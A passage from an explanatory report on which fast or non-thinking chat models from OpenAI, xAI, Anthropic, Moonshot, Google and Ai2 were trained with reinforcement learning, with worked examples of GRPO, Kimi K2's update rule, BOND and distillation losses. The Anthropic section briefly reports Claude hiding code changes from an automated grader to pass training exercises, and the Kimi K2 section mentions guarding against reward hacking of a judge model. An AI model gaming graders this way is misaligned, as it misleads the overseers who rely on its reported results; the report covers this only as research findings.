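The evidence is also narrow. The models in the steering and patching experiments have at most 8 billion parameters, whereas A.X K1 and Inkling have hundreds of billions, and larger models might separate their modes more or less sharply. All of those experiments use competition mathematics, where thinking helps most, so leakage may matter much less when someone asks for a recipe or a summary.

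More importantly for the question of predictors, these experiments measure accuracy, length, reflection words and activations, not whether a model pursues goals. Saying "wait" and correcting a sum doesn't show that a model has any goal beyond the sum, and a model that answers in one line could still have learned to prefer whatever its graders liked. Switching thinking off removes most of the visible deliberation, including some of the evidence an observer might use to tell whether a model pursues goals.

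## What do OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic say about how their fast tiers were trained?

Alibaba and SK Telecom published enough about their hybrid models for outsiders to see where in training they used RL. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have not published comparable recipes for their fast products. They have published launch posts, help pages and system cards instead. System cards, which companies release with their models, mostly report safety tests and often include only a paragraph or two about training. This section therefore relies partly on the companies' own statements and partly on inference.

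### Instant: from a separate model to a slider setting

Until August 2026, quick answers in ChatGPT came from models with "Instant" in their names. Since then, Instant has been the lowest setting on a slider that controls how long the model thinks.

| Period in 2026 | Model behind an Instant answer | What "Instant" names |
|---|---|---|
| From March | GPT-5.3 Instant | A separately named model |
| From May | GPT-5.5 Instant | A separately named model, run at low reasoning effort |
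| From August | GPT-5.6 Sol (Plus and Pro plans) | The lowest effort setting of a model that can also think at length |
| Since the GPT-6 release | GPT-6 Sol, then GPT-6.2 (paid plans) | The same |

The change came on August 6. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) says that for Plus and Pro subscribers, "the same model now powers both Instant responses and deeper reasoning". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card from the same day, lists the updated Sol and the smaller Luna as replacements for GPT-5.5 Instant.

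At least one technology site reported that the lowest setting still ran on GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's two pages rule this out for Plus and Pro users. It could have been true of free accounts for a few days, because OpenAI moved those to Luna over that week. Neither page gives a date for Business or Enterprise accounts.

The August models differ somewhat from the ones OpenAI released under the same names in July. OpenAI tuned the August version of Sol for everyday chat and kept the July version in its coding tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work. In ordinary chat, though, a Plus subscriber gets both instant answers and answers produced after long reasoning from the August version.

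GPT-6 Sol kept this arrangement. According to OpenAI's current help page, Instant and the three levels above it also use GPT-6.2 for people whose model menu already shows GPT-6.2. Anyone who deliberately chose GPT-5.6 Sol stays on that model. On paid plans, "Instant" has thus referred to at least five models in 2026.

The model may still do some thinking when a user is on Instant. Business customers have a setting called "Higher intelligence", which OpenAI says controls whether ChatGPT adds thinking automatically while the user is on Instant. The system cards list Instant at a "low" or "lowest" reasoning effort but don't specify whether the model then writes a short reasoning trace or none.

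### Where OpenAI mentions RL and where it does not

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), which covers the whole GPT-5.6 family, has the clearest statement: "OpenAI reasoning models are trained to reason through reinforcement learning." It adds that these models can produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond, and that training teaches them to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The passage explains how the models learn to reason, but not what kinds of reinforcement learning, if any, OpenAI uses for other purposes, such as making answers friendlier or safer.

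The system cards for the Instant line don't include that passage. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) covers only data. It lists text from the public internet, material from partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers, followed by a few sentences on filtering. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has nearly the same text. Neither card mentions RL.

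The August card covers models that think at length when a user moves the slider, and OpenAI tested their capabilities at maximum reasoning effort. Yet its training section also covers only data, with no mention of RL. Since OpenAI can leave the RL passage out of a card for a reasoning model, the difference between these two cards and the July one is very weak evidence that OpenAI uses RL for its thinking models and not for its Instant models. The passage is probably missing from the August card because the August models replaced an Instant model and whoever wrote the card started from the previous Instant card.

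The August version of Sol was therefore very probably trained with RL, but this is an inference from OpenAI's general statement about its reasoning models, which include Sol. OpenAI also calls the August release an update of Sol, which suggests that it started from the July weights, but the company does not describe the procedure.

Despite its name, GPT-5.5 Instant could think, though it was a different model from GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI ran it in ChatGPT at a low reasoning effort but tested its hacking skills at a much higher one, "xhigh". The tests had 13 scenarios in which the model had to break into simulated computer networks. It got 16 attempts at each scenario and passed if it succeeded at least once. GPT-5.5 Instant passed ten scenarios, compared with twelve for GPT-5.5 Thinking and nine for GPT-5.4 Thinking, from the previous generation.

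An effort setting does not prove that a model had RL, because K2-V2 learned to use three effort levels purely by imitating examples. OpenAI's statement about its reasoning models supplies most of the missing evidence. Some doubt remains about whether OpenAI would count GPT-5.5 Instant as a "reasoning model", since the card contrasts Instant with Thinking throughout. Still, Instant at high effort does better than last generation's Thinking model on a test like this, so it was clearly not a simple chat model left out of OpenAI's reasoning programme.

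There is less evidence about GPT-5.3 Instant. Its card doesn't mention a reasoning effort, so the general statement about reasoning models may not apply to it. OpenAI has not said whether it trained the model with RL, but circumstantial evidence suggests that it did. RLHF had been standard for chat models since InstructGPT, and in 2025, when OpenAI explained why an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, it described using RL on that model, an older chat model with no thinking mode. It would be surprising if OpenAI had dropped RL for its most widely used product without saying so. Whether GPT-5.3 Instant also had RL on verifiable tasks is unknown.

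According to the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations on "the base model, without system-level safeguards". Here "base model" means the finished chat model without the filters and monitors that surround it in ChatGPT, though a reader could mistake it for a model trained only to predict text. The same card mentions training the model to refuse dangerous requests and to respond safely to people at risk of self-harm, which is post-training by definition. The equivalent sentence in the August card uses only "the model".

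The same argument applies to the GPT-6 models as to GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol uses reasoning at every level from Medium up, so OpenAI's general statement about its reasoning models should cover it, although that statement predates GPT-6. The help page is a guide to choosing a model and contains nothing about training.

### GPT-5.6 Luna, the free default

On ChatGPT's free plan, both instant replies and "Think" come from Luna, a smaller model in the same family as Sol. In August, OpenAI made Luna the default on that plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan, with unlimited text chats.

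The evidence for RL is stronger for Luna than for the old Instant models, because the July card covers Luna by name and describes RL in its training section. The natural reading is that OpenAI trained Luna to reason through RL. But the passage is about "OpenAI reasoning models" in general, and companies often train a small model on a larger one's answers to give it the same abilities. OpenAI does not specify how much of Luna's reasoning came from RL on Luna itself and how much, if any, came from imitating Sol. In either case, RL shaped Luna's behaviour, whether directly or through Sol's answers.

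Luna's test results also suggest that a free, fast model need not be a simple one. At maximum effort, the August version scored 83% on a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, counting refusals as successes. That was slightly higher than Sol's score and above OpenAI's expert baseline of 80%. It passed 8 of 13 simulated network attacks, compared with 10 of 12 for Sol. OpenAI places Luna in its "High" risk category for both biology and cybersecurity, which brings extra safeguards.

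OpenAI ran capability tests on the two August models at maximum effort, to find an upper limit, and safety tests at the lowest effort, because that setting accounts for "the vast majority of usage". So the typical ChatGPT answer in August 2026 came from a model that could think at length but was running at its lowest effort setting. ChatGPT had a billion weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI.

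### xAI: one set of weights under two names

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, has made the most direct statement of the three. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast* (2025) introduced the model in September 2025 as a "unified architecture" in which the same weights handle both long reasoning and quick responses. A system prompt determines which of the two a user gets. xAI also says that it trained Grok 4 Fast "end-to-end with tool-use reinforcement learning", meaning RL in which the model practises using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code.

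Further down the same launch post, xAI lists two products for developers. One is called grok-4-fast-reasoning and the other grok-4-fast-non-reasoning, and both have the same price and the same limit on input length. The post shows that the non-reasoning product is an RL-trained model given a different instruction. A developer who sees only the price list would reasonably take the two products for separate networks with separate training histories.

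RL also contributed to Grok 4 Fast's speed. xAI used it to raise what it calls intelligence density, roughly a model's performance per thinking token. Grok 4 Fast matched the larger Grok 4 on xAI's benchmarks with 40% fewer thinking tokens on average. On the 2025 AIME, for example, it scored 92.0% and Grok 4 scored 91.7%.

Most of the saving for customers had a different origin, however. xAI puts the total fall in the cost of reaching Grok 4's performance at 98%. If the new model uses 60% as many thinking tokens and $r$ is the ratio of the new price per token to the old one, then

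$$0.6 \times r \approx 0.02, \qquad r \approx \tfrac{1}{30}.$$

Shorter thinking cut the cost by less than half, and the rest of the saving came from a price per token about one-thirtieth as high. The non-reasoning version also benefits from the lower price, but it gains little from shorter thinking because it does little or no thinking.

xAI leaves one thing unstated that SK Telecom disclosed for A.X K1: whether it also scored quick answers during RL, or only answers that followed a reasoning trace. The answer would matter for how strongly RL shaped the quick mode. It makes no difference to whether grok-4-fast-non-reasoning is a non-RL model. It is not one, because the weights are the same.

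Information about RL training can get lost between a developer and a reseller, as it did with Grok 4 Fast's successor. Microsoft's *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning*, a page in the company's catalogue of AI models, describes Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning as the "instant-response variant" of xAI's tool-calling model and says this variant skips writing thinking tokens. That wording suggests shared weights, as in Grok 4 Fast, but doesn't confirm them. Microsoft adds that "as a non-reasoning model" it gives "pattern-matched, efficient answers", and doesn't mention RL. A reader who knew only this page could easily picture something close to a plain next-token predictor, which is very likely wrong given how xAI built the previous version.

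### Anthropic: an explicit disclosure, then a vaguer one

Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, fast and cheap models. By default, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered rapidly without thinking first, though users could turn on an "extended thinking mode". Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model lists "reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback" among the methods used to train it after pretraining. With AI feedback, another model judges the answers in place of people.

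RLHF can be a loose term, but another passage in the card removes most of the doubt about how Haiku 4.5 was trained. It says that as models become more capable, "agentic episodes in reinforcement learning" more often reach the limit on how much text a model can hold at once. An episode is one complete attempt at a many-step task, and training on such attempts is RL in the strict sense. Anthropic therefore trained Haiku 4.5 to track how much space it had left, so that it would neither give up early nor get cut off. The card also has a section titled "Reinforcement-learning behavior review".

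Haiku 4.5's safety results were almost the same with and without extended thinking. It responded harmlessly to 99.40% of prohibited requests by default and 99.36% with extended thinking, and it wrongly refused 0.04% and 0.01% of acceptable requests, respectively. These differences are within the margins of error, so the training that taught the model when to refuse, whatever methods it used, also worked when the model answered without extended thinking. The figures do not show how much of this was due to RL, because supervised examples of refusals could have had the same effect.

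Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 on October 7, 2026. Its public summary of the model's training is less specific and appears in its Transparency Hub, a collection of short reports on its models. Anthropic (2026) says only that the model "underwent substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant with the values described in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. The summary contains no mention of human feedback, AI feedback or RL.

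Anthropic uses the same sentence for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which are larger and more expensive, so the wording is not evidence of a change of method for the small model. If it meant that Haiku had no RL, it would mean the same for Opus, a model whose thinking customers cannot turn off. The summary also condenses a much longer system card, so details missing from the summary may still be in the card.

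In the entry for Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic reports that during some training exercises it saw Claude hide changes to code from "the automated system that graded its work" in order to pass. Training in which a program grades a model's work is RL on verifiable tasks, or something very close to it. Anthropic refers only to "Claude" and does not identify the models involved, but the passage does show that the company's current training includes this kind of grading, which the standard sentence about post-training omits.

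The summary strongly suggests that Anthropic used RL to train Haiku 5.5 itself, but Anthropic doesn't state this there. Anthropic could instead have trained the model entirely on examples, some of them from larger models. The summary lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data, but the entries for Sonnet and Opus list it too.

Haiku 5.5 also has "adaptive thinking" on by default, at medium effort, and decides when and how much to think, according to Anthropic's developer page *Claude Haiku 5.5*. Anthropic still rates its speed as "Fastest" among the current models. Input prices start at $0.10 per million tokens, compared with $4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) suggests using it for quick, repetitive jobs such as summaries, database queries and live customer support. "Haiku" has always been the name of a size and price class, and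 the default setting for thinking in that class changed from off in October 2025 to on a year later.

### Faster serving

Some fast options, such as Anthropic's fast mode and OpenAI's Ultrafast mode for GPT-6 Astra, change only how the company serves the model. For example, a provider can speed up a model by letting fewer customers share each chip at once. The fast and ordinary versions have the same weights, so they had the same training, including any RL. Given OpenAI's general statement about its reasoning models, GPT-6 Astra was almost certainly trained with RL.

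### Would the EU's training summary reveal RL?

The companies' own documents are patchy. The European Union's AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is a completed seven-page form dated July 29, 2026.

The first part identifies the company and the model and gives the amount of training data in very broad ranges. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI ticked the highest range in every category: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The second and longest part goes through the sources of the data:

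- public datasets, of which OpenAI names only Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages
- licensed and other private data
- pages collected by OpenAI's own web crawler
- user data, including conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' privacy settings
- synthetic data, meaning data generated by AI models
- anything else

The last part deals with copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

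None of these fields covers training methods. The form records where content came from, whereas SFT and RL differ in how a developer uses it. Suppose two companies start from the same base model and the same 100,000 mathematics problems. One has an older model write solutions and trains the new model to imitate them. The other uses the older model's solutions only to work out the correct final answers, then has the new model attempt the problems and rewards the correct attempts. Both would report mathematics problems and synthetic data from the older model, so their forms could be identical even though only the second company used RL.

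OpenAI's answers on the form for GPT-5.5 don't show whether the data was used for SFT or RL. Under "other sources", OpenAI reports that it worked with experienced professionals to create data representing real-world knowledge work. Those professionals could have written model answers for SFT, tasks and marking schemes for RL, or both. The synthetic examples cover instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety, which are all common subjects for both methods. A reader could not tell from the form alone that GPT-5.5 was trained with RL, so the same entries for another model would not rule RL out.

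The form is more useful for finding out what a model learned from. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4 among the models that generated synthetic data for GPT-5.5. There was never a GPT-5.4 Instant, as OpenAI notes in the card for its successor, so this was presumably the reasoning model, which OpenAI would have trained with RL. If so, even a version of GPT-5.5 trained without RL would have learned partly from an RL-trained model's output.

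Companies use the form's "model dependencies" field to state whether a model is a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one, and OpenAI answers that GPT-5.5 is not. A separate form for GPT-5.5 Instant could have shown whether OpenAI built it from the same weights as GPT-5.5 Thinking, but OpenAI also applies the GPT-5.5 form to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle." GPT-5.5 Instant came out twelve days after GPT-5.5 reached the European market, and the form does not name it.

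## How are chat models that never had a thinking mode trained?

Several developers have published detailed training recipes for chat models with no thinking mode. All the recipes below include RL, even though such models seem more likely to have been trained without it than the fast settings of OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. In each recipe, some of the RL used verifiable tasks, the kind usually associated with reasoning models.

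### Two chat models from before R1

Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-V3 both came out in late 2024, shortly before DeepSeek released R1. In a small, targeted final stage of Tülu 3's training, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) rewarded correct answers to school and competition mathematics, and compliance with instructions that a program can check. In the largest version (405 billion parameters), this stage raised the score on the MATH benchmark from 59.9 to 67.3, but the average over all the tests that Lambert and colleagues ran rose only from 79.6 to 80.7.

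DeepSeek used RL on a wider range of requests, including coding, mathematics, writing, role-play and question answering, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It checked answers with rules where it could. The model had to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a script could check it, and a compiler ran test cases on its programs. For other questions, DeepSeek trained a reward model, starting from V3's own SFT checkpoint. If a reference answer existed, the reward model judged whether V3's answer matched it. For creative writing and similar tasks, it scored the answer without a reference.

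V3 is also an early example of a chat model whose label could wrongly suggest that it was trained without RL. DeepSeek classed it among "non-o1-like models", and it scored 39.2% on the 2024 AIME, well ahead of the next best chat models in the comparison, which scored 23.3%. RL only partly explains the lead, because DeepSeek also drew some of V3's SFT data from an internal version of R1.

### Group-relative RL on four short answers

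DeepSeek trained V3 with GRPO, the group-based RL method that Alibaba later used for Qwen3. A small example shows what the method requires of an answer. Suppose the question is "What is 17 × 24?" and the model writes four answers, each just a number: 408, 398, 418 and 428. A script gives the first answer a reward of 1 and the others 0. GRPO then converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_4)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_4)}.$$

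The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2}{4}} \approx 0.433.$$

The correct answer therefore gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong answer gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Some software computes the standard deviation by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which gives +1.5 and −0.5. The weights quoted earlier for Qwen3-8B use $n-1$.

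Next, the training adjusts the model's weights. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability that the updated model gives to answer $i$, divided by the probability that the model gave it when it wrote the answer. DeepSeek maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

over the group, minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. This makes "408" more likely and the other three answers less likely. The clipping limits the size of each change. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the model gains nothing by making "408" more than 20% likelier before the next batch of answers.

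This calculation uses only rewards and the probabilities of texts, so it doesn't require a reasoning trace. A text can be a single number or thirty pages of deliberation followed by a number. However, GRPO needs a group with mixed results, because if all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

DeepSeek used the same RL algorithm to train R1-Zero, an experimental model that produced long reasoning traces, directly from V3's base model. But it asked for those traces separately from the algorithm. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), R1-Zero's prompt template called for reasoning before the answer, and a format reward encouraged the model to put that reasoning between thinking tags. Reflection and trying alternatives did emerge during RL, but the template and the format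 reward already called for a separate reasoning section where they could appear.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that DeepSeek started the final R1 from the same base model as V3 and reused V3's SFT examples for non-reasoning tasks. DeepSeek therefore post-trained the same base model in two different ways within a few weeks, and used GRPO in both.

### Kimi K2: what Moonshot rewarded

*Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes the rewards for Moonshot AI's chat model of the same name in unusual detail. The model has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token, and the paper compares it with other "non-thinking" models. Moonshot released both the base model and the finished chat model.

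Post-training began with SFT, and even this stage selected examples by their results. To teach K2 to use software tools, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools and generated over 20,000 artificial ones. It then simulated users with tasks, recorded attempts to complete them, and had a language model judge each attempt against a list of success criteria. Only successful attempts went into the training data. K2 learned from them by imitation, so this stage was not RL.

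Then came a joint RL stage that combined many kinds of task:

| Kind of task | What determined the reward |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, science and logic puzzles | A known answer |
| Complicated instructions | A program for checkable demands such as length, and a language model for the rest |
| Competitive programming | Test cases |
| Software engineering | Unit tests, run on code from real GitHub projects |
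| Faithfulness to sources | A judge model that looks for factual claims without support in the text provided |
| Safety | A judge model that decides whether an attack succeeded in getting an unsafe answer |

Moonshot groups all of these under "verifiable rewards", which stretches the term, because a unit test returns the same result every time but a judge model can be wrong or fooled. Moonshot evidently worried about this, because it added a check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

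For the mathematics and logic tasks, Moonshot first measured how often the SFT model solved each problem. It kept only those of moderate difficulty because, as in the GRPO example, a group of answers that all succeed or all fail gives little or no signal. The logic puzzles included Sudoku, Morse code and sums in which letters stand for digits. For software engineering, Moonshot built a system that could run more than 10,000 isolated test environments at once, which suggests that RL was a large undertaking.

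### Kimi K2 as its own judge

No script can decide which of two short stories is better, so for requests like creative writing, Moonshot had K2 judge its own answers. K2 wrote several answers to a prompt, then acted as a critic, comparing them in pairs against written criteria and ranking them. Higher-ranked answers earned more reward.

The criteria fell into three sets. The core set described the values Moonshot wanted its assistant to have. The second targeted reward hacking, meaning ways of pleasing the critic without giving a better answer. Moonshot's data team wrote the third for particular kinds of request.

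A model that judges its own answers could reinforce its own biases. If the critic overrated confident answers, for example, training would make the answers more confident and nothing would correct the critic. To guard against this, Moonshot trained the critic on existing preference data during SFT, before RL began. During RL, it kept updating the critic using K2's new attempts at verifiable tasks, where the correct judgment was known.

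Moonshot reports that this second safeguard, practice on tasks with known answers, also improved the critic's judgement of open-ended tasks. That is plausible for work such as explaining a proof, where quality depends largely on correctness. It is harder to see how practice on arithmetic would improve the critic's judgement of poetry.

K2's RL covered ordinary chat as well as mathematics. Moonshot used the self-critique reward to train the model on creative writing and open-ended questions, so its everyday replies did not come from imitation alone.

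### Kimi K2's update rule and its limits on length

Moonshot did not use GRPO. For each answer in a group, it minimised the squared error

$$\big(d_i - \tau \log \rho_i\big)^2.$$

Here $d_i$ is the answer's reward minus the group's mean reward, $\rho_i$ is the same probability ratio as in GRPO, and $\tau$ controls how cautiously the model changes. The error is zero when

$$\rho_i = e^{d_i/\tau}.$$

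This rule has the same form as DPO's starting point, the exact solution of the RLHF objective, but with the mean reward in place of the $Z(x)$ term. In the multiplication example, the correct answer's reward is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong answer's is 0.25 below it. If $\tau$ were 1, the rule would push the model towards making "408" about 2.1 times as likely as before and each wrong answer about 0.8 times as likely.

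Unlike GRPO, Moonshot's rule does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. The difference is largest when correct answers are rare. If one answer in a hundred is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 9.9, while Moonshot's rule gives it 0.99. Neither calculation depends on whether the answer contains a reasoning trace.

RL that rewards correct answers tends to make answers longer, as the experiments on Qwen3's non-thinking mode showed. Moonshot knew this and judged that, outside reasoning tasks, the extra length often does not justify its cost. It therefore set a maximum number of tokens per answer for each type of task. The training system cut off and penalized answers that went over the limit.

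K2's length limit gives two correct answers the same reward as long as both fit within it, whereas Inkling's per-token penalty always favours the shorter one. Training therefore pushed K2 to stay within the limit, but not to be as brief as possible. This left room for K2 to work through problems in its visible answer, and it probably does, since it scored 49.5% on the 2025 AIME "without extended thinking" and few people could solve such problems without writing anything down.

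K2's relatively short answers are therefore partly a result of RL, not a sign that K2 was trained without it.

*Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot had the model answer more randomly early in the RL stage, so that it would try different approaches, and reduced the randomness later. Moonshot also added an imitation loss on hand-picked examples, to keep the rest of the RL training from making K2 forget them. This loss is the part of the stage closest to ordinary next-token prediction.

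### Gemma 3: RL for models that run on a laptop

Google DeepMind designed its Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters, to run on phones, laptops and single graphics cards, whereas a trillion-parameter model like K2 needs a data centre. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the largest Gemma 3 model with "other non-thinking open models", including DeepSeek-V3.

Google post-trained Gemma 3 with distillation from a larger instruction-tuned model and with RL. The RL rewards came mainly from reward models trained on human feedback, the results of running the model's code, and known answers to mathematics problems. The goals of post-training included improving helpfulness, reasoning, instruction following and multilingual ability, and reducing harmful output.

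The 27-billion-parameter model scored 89.0 on MATH, compared with 55.6 for the Gemma 2 model of the same size. The gain can't all be attributed to RL, because Google also changed the pretraining data and the distillation. But the comparison shows how much a model can improve at mathematics between generations without a thinking mode.

Google based the RL stage partly on a method called BOND, short for best-of-N distillation. A simple way to get a better answer from a model is to have it write several and keep the best. BOND trains the model to produce something of that quality on the first try. In the version that *BOND* (2024) derives, the training compares each new answer $y$ with two answers from an "anchor" model. If $r$ is the score from the reward model, the reward used for training is

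$$r_{\mathrm{BOND}}(y) = \begin{cases} -\log 16 & \text{if } r(y) \text{ is no higher than either anchor score,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The number 16 comes from the method's goal of rewarding an answer with the logarithm of its quantile, the share of the anchor's answers that score no higher. An answer of median quality should therefore get $\log \tfrac{1}{2}$ on average. Such an answer loses to both anchor answers a quarter of the time, so a penalty of $\log 16$ for each double loss gives the right average, $-\tfrac{1}{4}\log 16 = \log \tfrac{1}{2}$. Google used "improved versions" of BOND for Gemma 3, so the exact formula may differ there. As with GRPO, the reward depends on how an answer scores against other answers, and this comparison works as easily for a two-line reply as for a long one.

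### Olmo 3 Instruct: a chat model with a reasoning ancestor

Ai2 then applied the Tülu 3 recipe to its own base models. It trained OLMo 2 1B Instruct with SFT, DPO and two stages of RL on verifiable tasks, according to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026). In late 2025, Ai2 introduced Olmo 3, with separate Think and Instruct models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) calls the Instruct version "a non-reasoning model" and says that it was built for everyday requests, such as advice and looking things up, which seldom need long reasoning.

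Ai2 started the Instruct model's post-training from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, which had already learned to write reasoning traces, rather than from the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of this checkpoint had trained on about 2.3 million traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Ai2 then fine-tuned it on about 2.2 million examples without traces, which taught it to answer directly.

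Ai2 built the Instruct model, which has no thinking mode, from an earlier model that had one because this worked better. In a test with an intermediate 7B checkpoint, training on thinking examples first raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8. The MATH score rose by 5.6 points, while open-ended chat barely improved. The extra training did not make the Instruct model's answers longer.

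Ai2 next trained the model with DPO on about 260,000 pairs of answers. For many of the pairs, a large Qwen3 model wrote the preferred answer and a very small one wrote the rejected answer, both with thinking turned off. Ai2 also adjusted the data to discourage long-winded replies. The last stage was RL on verifiable tasks, meant to improve the model's abilities while keeping its answers short.

### How much less RL do chat models get?

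People sometimes say that chat models get less RL than reasoning models. For Olmo 3, outsiders can check, because Ai2 published the computing cost of every stage. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, set out the figures as part of a study of the project's energy use. The GPU hours below add together the two halves of RL, generating answers and updating the weights:

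| | 7B Instruct | 7B Think | 32B Instruct | 32B Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens used to update the model in RL | 679 million | 8.7 billion | 564 million | 18.7 billion |
| GPU hours spent on RL | 3,777 | 9,760 | 5,706 | 95,900 |
| RL's share of the variant's own post-training hours | 91% | 97% | 80% | 99% |

At the larger size, the Think model processed 33 times as many tokens in RL as the Instruct model and used 17 times as many GPU hours. At the smaller size, it processed 13 times as many tokens but used only 2.6 times as many GPU hours. The Instruct model had less RL in every comparison, but how much less depends heavily on the model and the measure.

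Token counts probably exaggerate the difference in how much the models learned from reward, because each attempt at a problem gets one reward regardless of its length. The reasoning models' attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens each, the Think model's 18.7 billion tokens would make about 1.9 million attempts. If the Instruct model's attempts averaged 1,000 tokens, a figure assumed only for illustration, its 564 million tokens would make about 560,000 attempts. The Think model would then have had a little over three times as many scored attempts, despite using 33 times as many tokens.

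The last row of the table counts only the GPU hours that Ai2 spent specifically on the Instruct model. RL took 80% of those hours, but they leave out the SFT on reasoning traces that both models share. If that shared stage counts in full towards 32B Instruct, RL's share falls to about 23%. The 5,706 hours of RL equal about half a percent of the roughly one million GPU hours spent on pretraining.

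Small amounts of RL can still have large effects. On the 2025 AIME, the 32B Instruct model scored 8.2% after SFT, 23.3% after DPO and 57.9% after RL. Most of the improvement came in the RL stage, which used a thirty-third of the RL tokens that the Think model received.

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Google give no comparable totals for the chat models above. But Moonshot writes that K2, a chat model, continued to scale up RL "in both task diversity and training FLOPs" from the work on K1.5, its earlier reasoning model. FLOPs measure computation, so K2 probably had more RL than K1.5, and ranking the two by whether they think would put them in the wrong order.

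### Separate chat models in 2026

Most of these developers have since moved towards models that can think:

- **Moonshot** updated K2 in September 2025 and later released K2.5 and K2.6. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) lists results for both with thinking turned on.
- **Google** followed Gemma 3 with Gemma 4. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), researchers built on its released 31-billion-parameter chat model and ran GRPO with reasoning enabled.
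- **Alibaba** had split Qwen3 into Instruct and Thinking models in 2025, but returned to a single model with Qwen3.5. It thinks by default and lets developers turn thinking off, according to NVIDIA's page for the model.
- **Mistral**, a French company, combined its instruction, reasoning and coding models in Mistral Medium 3.5 in April 2026. The model has an adjustable reasoning effort, according to the tracking site labindex's *mistral medium 3.5* entry.

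DeepSeek and Moonshot have also published reports on newer models, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) cites both with 2026 dates.

The thinking mark in the *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* table shows how the researchers ran a model, not what the model can do. The table lists Claude Haiku 4.5 once with the mark and once without. The missing mark next to Kimi K2.7 Code therefore doesn't show that the model has no thinking mode.

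At least one developer still offers a separate chat model. Ling-2.6-1T, an open-weights model with a trillion parameters, competes as a non-thinking model on tests that include the 2026 AIME. Its selling point is that customers do not pay for hundreds of reasoning tokens before each answer. Its developer trained it on chains of thought in mid-training, between pretraining and post-training, so that it would learn the reasoning without having to write it out. Neither that description nor the "non-thinking" label shows how much RL followed.

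## Does a small model inherit reinforcement learning from the model it was distilled from?

RL is expensive, so a company that has already used it on a large model has good reason not to repeat it on a small one. Instead, it can train the small model to imitate the large one, which is called distillation. The small model, or student, may have had no RL of its own, even though most of what it learned after pretraining came from a large model, or teacher, that was trained with RL.

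### Three ways to copy a teacher

In the simplest form of distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's written answers. The teacher answers a set of prompts, the developer usually discards the bad answers, and the student trains on the rest with the ordinary SFT loss. A company can do this with somebody else's model, because it needs only the text.

A developer with access to the teacher's token probabilities can have the student match those. Suppose a passage begins "The capital of Australia is" and the teacher gives 90% to "Canberra" and 6% to "Sydney". A written answer would normally show only "Canberra", whereas the probabilities also show which mistake is most likely. The usual loss at each position is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

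$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S) = \sum_{v} \pi_T(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)},$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_S$ is the student and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary.

In both of these forms, the student usually learns from text it did not write. If it later makes a mistake that its teacher would not have made, it has had little practice at continuing from there. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer. The teacher then reads the answer and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) gives the objective as the reverse KL divergence, in which the student's probabilities come first:

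$$\min_{\pi_S}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

The forward divergence mainly penalises a student for being unlikely to write things the teacher might, while the reverse divergence mainly penalises it for writing things the teacher would not. Calculating either over a whole vocabulary takes a lot of compute, so the most common version of on-policy distillation scores only the token the student wrote.

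### How close is on-policy distillation to RL?

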